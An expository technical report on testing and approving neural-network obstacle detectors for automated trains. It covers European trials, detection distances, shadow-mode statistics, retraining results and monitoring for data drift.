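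Digitale Schiene Deutschland's project overview, *AutomatedTrain*, describes two test trains with nearly identical hardware but different software. One, a Siemens Mireo, drove itself from a siding to a platform at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath at up to 40 km/h. Its software compared detected objects with a digital map to avoid classifying a signal post as an obstacle. A separate module then decided whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre.

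The other train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried Bosch's detector in shadow mode, so the detector recorded what it would have done but could not control the train. The train moved to the Stuttgart area in February 2026 and then began collecting data between Esslingen and Kirchheim. The detector therefore ran there for at most about seven months before the project ended, a period that did not include a complete winter.

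### Technically feasible, but not approved

No authority appears to have approved either train for driverless service. The Stuttgart train has no authorisation to run without a driver on the national network, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). A qualified driver drove it on every test run, and it kept its existing authorisation because the detector did not affect its other systems.

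The testing company TÜV Süd assessed the project's requirements and architecture from phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126. These phases end before detailed design begins. Validation of the finished system is phase 9 and acceptance is phase 10, so the assessment does not show that the detector on either train works well enough.

Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* claims that the project showed technical feasibility and laid the groundwork for later approval. The driverless runs took place at a test centre, but a trade article, Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*, goes further than Siemens and places the demonstration on an open rail network.

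A single successful run can show that something is feasible, but not how often the system fails, which a safety claim depends on. A detector that missed one obstacle in five would still detect all five obstacles in a demonstration about a third of the time. Neither Siemens nor Digitale Schiene Deutschland gives detection rates, detection distances or numbers of false alarms in its account of the results. Siemens says that its safety platform puts the train into a safe state after any malfunction, but a network that overlooks a person may show no sign of a malfunction.

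### Detection distances from a Dutch train

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial with 49 runs in GoA4 mode between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train covered about 392 km in total in 9 hours 45 minutes, in daylight and mostly dry weather. It carried no passengers, and a safety driver was on board.

During these runs, the train relied on a stereo camera that could consistently detect people up to 50 m away. A second set of sensors, with lidar and a zoom camera, reached 70 m, but the engineers used it only while the train was stationary. The zoom camera could detect obstacles beyond 90 m, but the lidar returned too few points at that distance to locate them.

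Braakman and colleagues calculate that 50 m is enough to stop from 34 km/h, assuming a one-second delay and full braking at 1.1 m/s². With the more cautious braking values used earlier, it is enough only from about 23 km/h. The trains ran much faster on the main line, with a top speed that the researchers give as 80 km/h in one passage and up to 125 km/h in others. Even at 80 km/h, a train that first detected a person at 50 m would have hit them at about 75 km/h, so safety there depended on the driver. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside stations and yards. At that speed, the 8 km between the two towns would take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial.

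The system missed no obstacles after the engineers fixed early faults that had forced the safety driver to intervene. This is weak evidence, because the team made only about ten runs with a mannequin on the track, all at 20 km/h. Ten independent runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The mannequin also wore an adult's reflective vest, which made it easier to detect than a child in dark clothes. On a separate set of 600 pictures, the network missed some objects, mostly distant ones or those in crowds.

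False alarms came from people standing safely behind the platform line and, on curves, from trains on the next track. These false alarms often slowed the train in stations, but the researchers do not report a rate, so a railway cannot tell whether it would be acceptable in service.

### Depots first

Other trials have also stayed at low speed, on closed sites or under a driver's control. In February and March 2026, Italian engineers tested automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection on a hybrid train at San Donato, near Bologna, and demonstrated them on 17 March. FS Group's *FS digital automated train trials at San Donato* describes the setting as a controlled environment and contains no detection figures.

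The Czech railcar EDITA ran in a more realistic setting, the branch line with unprotected level crossings described earlier, although that line has no regular commercial service. The signalling company AŽD showed the train to experts there in September 2025, and Europe's Rail calls it the first autonomous passenger train in Europe demonstrated in an open environment. Gurnik and colleagues planned further tests for early 2026, in which the train would have to brake for obstacles and work with modules from different suppliers.

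A trial on the Berlin S-Bahn could provide the best data from ordinary service. Siemens' *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time*, from around 2024, describes a plan to equip up to ten trains with lidar and an infrared camera for a year. Drivers would drive as usual while the system recorded data in rain, fog and snow. One aim was to adjust the system to avoid false alarms. It would then become an emergency braking assistant for drivers, and later support automated driving at low speeds. The partners do not appear to have published any results.

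In RemODtrAIn, the successor to safe.trAIn, a human operator will remotely drive an ICE 4 high-speed train around a depot over a 5G mobile connection, with help from an AI obstacle detector. According to Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection*, the project has 17 million euros of public funding and will test the vehicle in 2028. It also plans to test obstacle detection in daily service on the Berlin S-Bahn.

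With a remote operator, an obstacle that the network misses leads to a collision only if the operator misses it too. This makes the network's task less critical, provided the operator keeps watching. A detector that is nearly always right could make it harder to stay alert, because people pay less attention when a machine rarely needs correcting. The operator also depends on the video connection and may see the same poor picture that the network receives.

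Depots are a sensible place to begin because trains move slowly there and most people near the tracks are staff. Oslo's tram operator has also started in a depot, with two trams. Europe's Rail's *Lessons learnt report on approval processes* (2023) found that tests in closed areas needed no new legislation but that autonomous functions in commercial traffic might. But success in a depot is little evidence that a system will work on faster lines, because braking from 120 km/h takes 36 times the distance needed at 20 km/h, not counting the distance travelled while the brakes build up.

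Outside Europe, the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Western Australia for several years. The trains run on a private railway through thinly populated country, so their record does not show that a neural network can protect people on a suburban line.

### How trained networks performed on new pictures

Trials also produce images for training neural networks. Deutsche Bahn collects them in its Data Factory, a set of shared tools for storing, labelling and using sensor recordings. *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such data improve Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, after it has been trained on everyday photographs.

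They retrained one copy on OSDaR23, a public dataset recorded in Hamburg, and another on RailGoerl24, which shows actors on a test track in Görlitz. To keep the actors safe, the Görlitz team filmed from a train reversing away from them. On test scenes from the same datasets, retraining nearly tripled the average precision when predicted boxes had to overlap the correct ones by at least 0.75.

The researchers then tested all three versions on newer Deutsche Bahn recordings. The scores in the next table are average precision, where 1 is perfect. The first and last columns use an overlap threshold of 0.5. The middle columns average the results over 0.5 and stricter thresholds, so their scores are lower.

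| Training | People | People of medium size in the picture | People smaller than 1,024 pixels in area | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs only | 0.617 | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Retrained on Hamburg pictures | 0.437 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.077 |
| Retrained on Görlitz pictures | 0.596 | 0.174 | 0.000 | not tested |

The large gains had almost disappeared. Retraining on Hamburg pictures made the network worse at detecting people, and the Görlitz version was about as good as the original. Even with the lowest detection threshold, the Görlitz version found only about 70% of the people. The Hamburg version learned to detect a few trains, most of which were far away and in the dark, but it still missed nearly all of them.

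The third results column, which covers people smaller than 1,024 pixels, matters most for open lines. In the camera image described earlier, a person is this small when more than about 220 m away. All three versions scored zero for people of this size.

Neumaier and colleagues call their results irrefutable evidence that off-the-shelf models are not good enough for autonomous trains. The results support that conclusion and also show that retraining on a small railway dataset is not enough. The detector is a 2015 design, and the researchers wanted to test their tools rather than build a product, so newer networks should do better. A supplier would still have to test them on each new line.

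The comparison left out pictures from the French railway SNCF because SNCF labels objects differently. Europe's Rail has since released a shared open dataset with standardised labels, which should make such comparisons easier.

### What shadow mode can measure

Shadow mode is well suited to measuring false alarms because engineers can check every time the detector would have braked. Ten trains that each run 3,000 hours a year would need about five weeks to collect the 3,000 hours calculated earlier for a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The same runs show whether the computer responds in time and how heat, vibration and dirt affect the sensors.

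Shadow mode provides much less evidence about missed obstacles. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 1,000 hours, those ten trains will meet about 30 a year. Collecting the 299 encounters needed to support a 1% target will then take ten years, or a thousand years if obstacles are a hundred times rarer.

Finding the misses would also require checking the recordings. One camera on each of the ten trains, at ten pictures a second, would take about a billion pictures a year. A person who looked at each for one second would need 300,000 hours.

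Engineers can find some of the misses in other ways. They can check the recording whenever the driver braked hard, although drivers overlook obstacles too. They can also check the pictures taken before a detection. If the detector first reports a stationary person at 60 m, the earlier pictures show how long that person had been visible. This method does not reveal people whom the detector never found.

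A second detector allows a rough estimate of the misses. Suppose that detector A finds 90 obstacles, detector B finds 80, and 75 of these are the same. If the two detectors work independently, the total number of obstacles is about

90 × 80 / 75 = 96

Together the two detectors found 95 obstacles, so they probably both missed one. But if the same obstacles are hard for both detectors, they both missed more than that, and as with the Bremen design, the estimate is least reliable for the obstacles that matter most.

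Shadow mode also cannot show how an encounter would have ended with the detector in control. If the driver sounds the horn and a person leaves the track, the encounter may end before the detector has to decide whether to brake. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but only by assuming how the person would have behaved. A railway therefore also needs staged encounters, in which it knows where every obstacle is and when the detector should react.

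### Noticing when performance declines

Data drift can make a network less reliable after approval even if nobody has changed it, and safe.trAIn left this as an open concern. AutomatedTrain developed a diagnosis system for faulty sensors, but only as a laboratory prototype.

Trains pass the same fixed objects, such as signal posts, every day, so engineers can use them to check the perception system. If the network can detect signal posts, engineers can record the distance at which it first detects each one. If the usual distance falls from 300 m to 250 m on one train but stays at 300 m on the others on the line, the fault is probably in that train's camera. If the distance falls on every train in November, the light or weather is a more likely cause. If it falls on only one section of the line, the surroundings there have probably changed.

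A network that detects posts may not detect people, so a railway could place a mannequin near the depot exit and require each train to detect it before entering service. This test would reveal a dirty or misaligned camera, but not a failure to detect children, crouching people or people against a different background.

Waiting for real misses would be too slow a way to detect a decline in the network's performance. Suppose 100 trains each run 3,000 hours a year and meet one dangerous obstacle every 1,000 hours. Of the 300 obstacles they meet each year, a network with a 1% miss rate would miss three on average. If the miss rate doubled, it would miss six on average. But even at the original rate, six or more misses would occur in about one year in twelve, so the railway could not be sure that the rate had changed. It would also have to learn of every miss, including those that did not cause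 a collision.

Moving trains to another line is easier to control because the railway knows about it in advance. The Data Factory results are a good reason to treat such a move as a change to the operational design domain and to repeat the shadow-mode runs and staged encounters before relying on the neural network there.

### Retraining an approved network

Retraining a network to correct a weakness means repeating its tests, and it can also affect the train's authorisation. Under the EU's interoperability directive, a modified vehicle needs a new authorisation if, among other reasons, the change could reduce its overall safety, as retraining an obstacle detector could. The supplier therefore has to assess each new version before installing it, and may have to apply for a new authorisation.

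Retraining can do more harm than an average score shows. After retraining on Hamburg pictures, the network's score rose slightly for trains and fell by much more for people, but its average for both types fell only from 0.308 to 0.257. This is another reason for an assessor to require separate results for each type of obstacle.

Recordings make this comparison easier. A detector in shadow mode does not influence the train, so engineers can run the new network on old recordings and compare its outputs with those of the previous version. Suppose the old version missed 30 of 3,000 staged encounters and the new one misses 20. The new version is better overall, but 12 of its 20 misses might be encounters that the old version handled correctly. Engineers would have to explain in the safety case why those 12 new failures are acceptable. The new version can then run in shadow mode on the trains while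 the old one stays in control. If the supplier also changes the camera, the old recordings become much less useful.

Europe's Rail's *Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (2026) examines a computing platform for functions up to SIL 4 on which suppliers could update hardware and software separately. A supplier could then replace a neural network without certifying the whole computer again, but would still have to show that the new network detects people reliably.

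Testing each new version on the track remains slow. If a test team can stage ten encounters a day, 299 encounters take a month, even when the detector misses none of them. Suppliers will therefore want to combine several corrections in one update. Until the update is ready, the railway has to decide whether trains can keep running with the known weakness, perhaps at a lower speed or with a driver in the conditions where it occurs.
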